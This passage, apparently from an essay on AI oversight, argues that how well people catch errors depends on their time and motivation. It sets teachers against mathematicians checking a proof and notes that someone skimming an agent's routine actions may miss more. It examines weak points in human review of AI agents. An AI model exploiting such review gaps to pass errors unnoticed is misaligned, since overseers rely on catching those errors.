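| Later complaints and tests will expose missed errors | Only if the harm becomes visible while people can still repair it |

Teachers miss errors even in work they understand, but their catch rate isn't necessarily an upper limit for reviewers of frontier models. The Greek teachers spent a few minutes on a survey, and LearnLM's tutors had seconds for each message. Nine mathematicians checking a famous proof have far more time, strong reasons to look for a mistake and no students waiting. They may well catch more than a teacher would, though someone skimming an agent's thousandth routine action may catch less.
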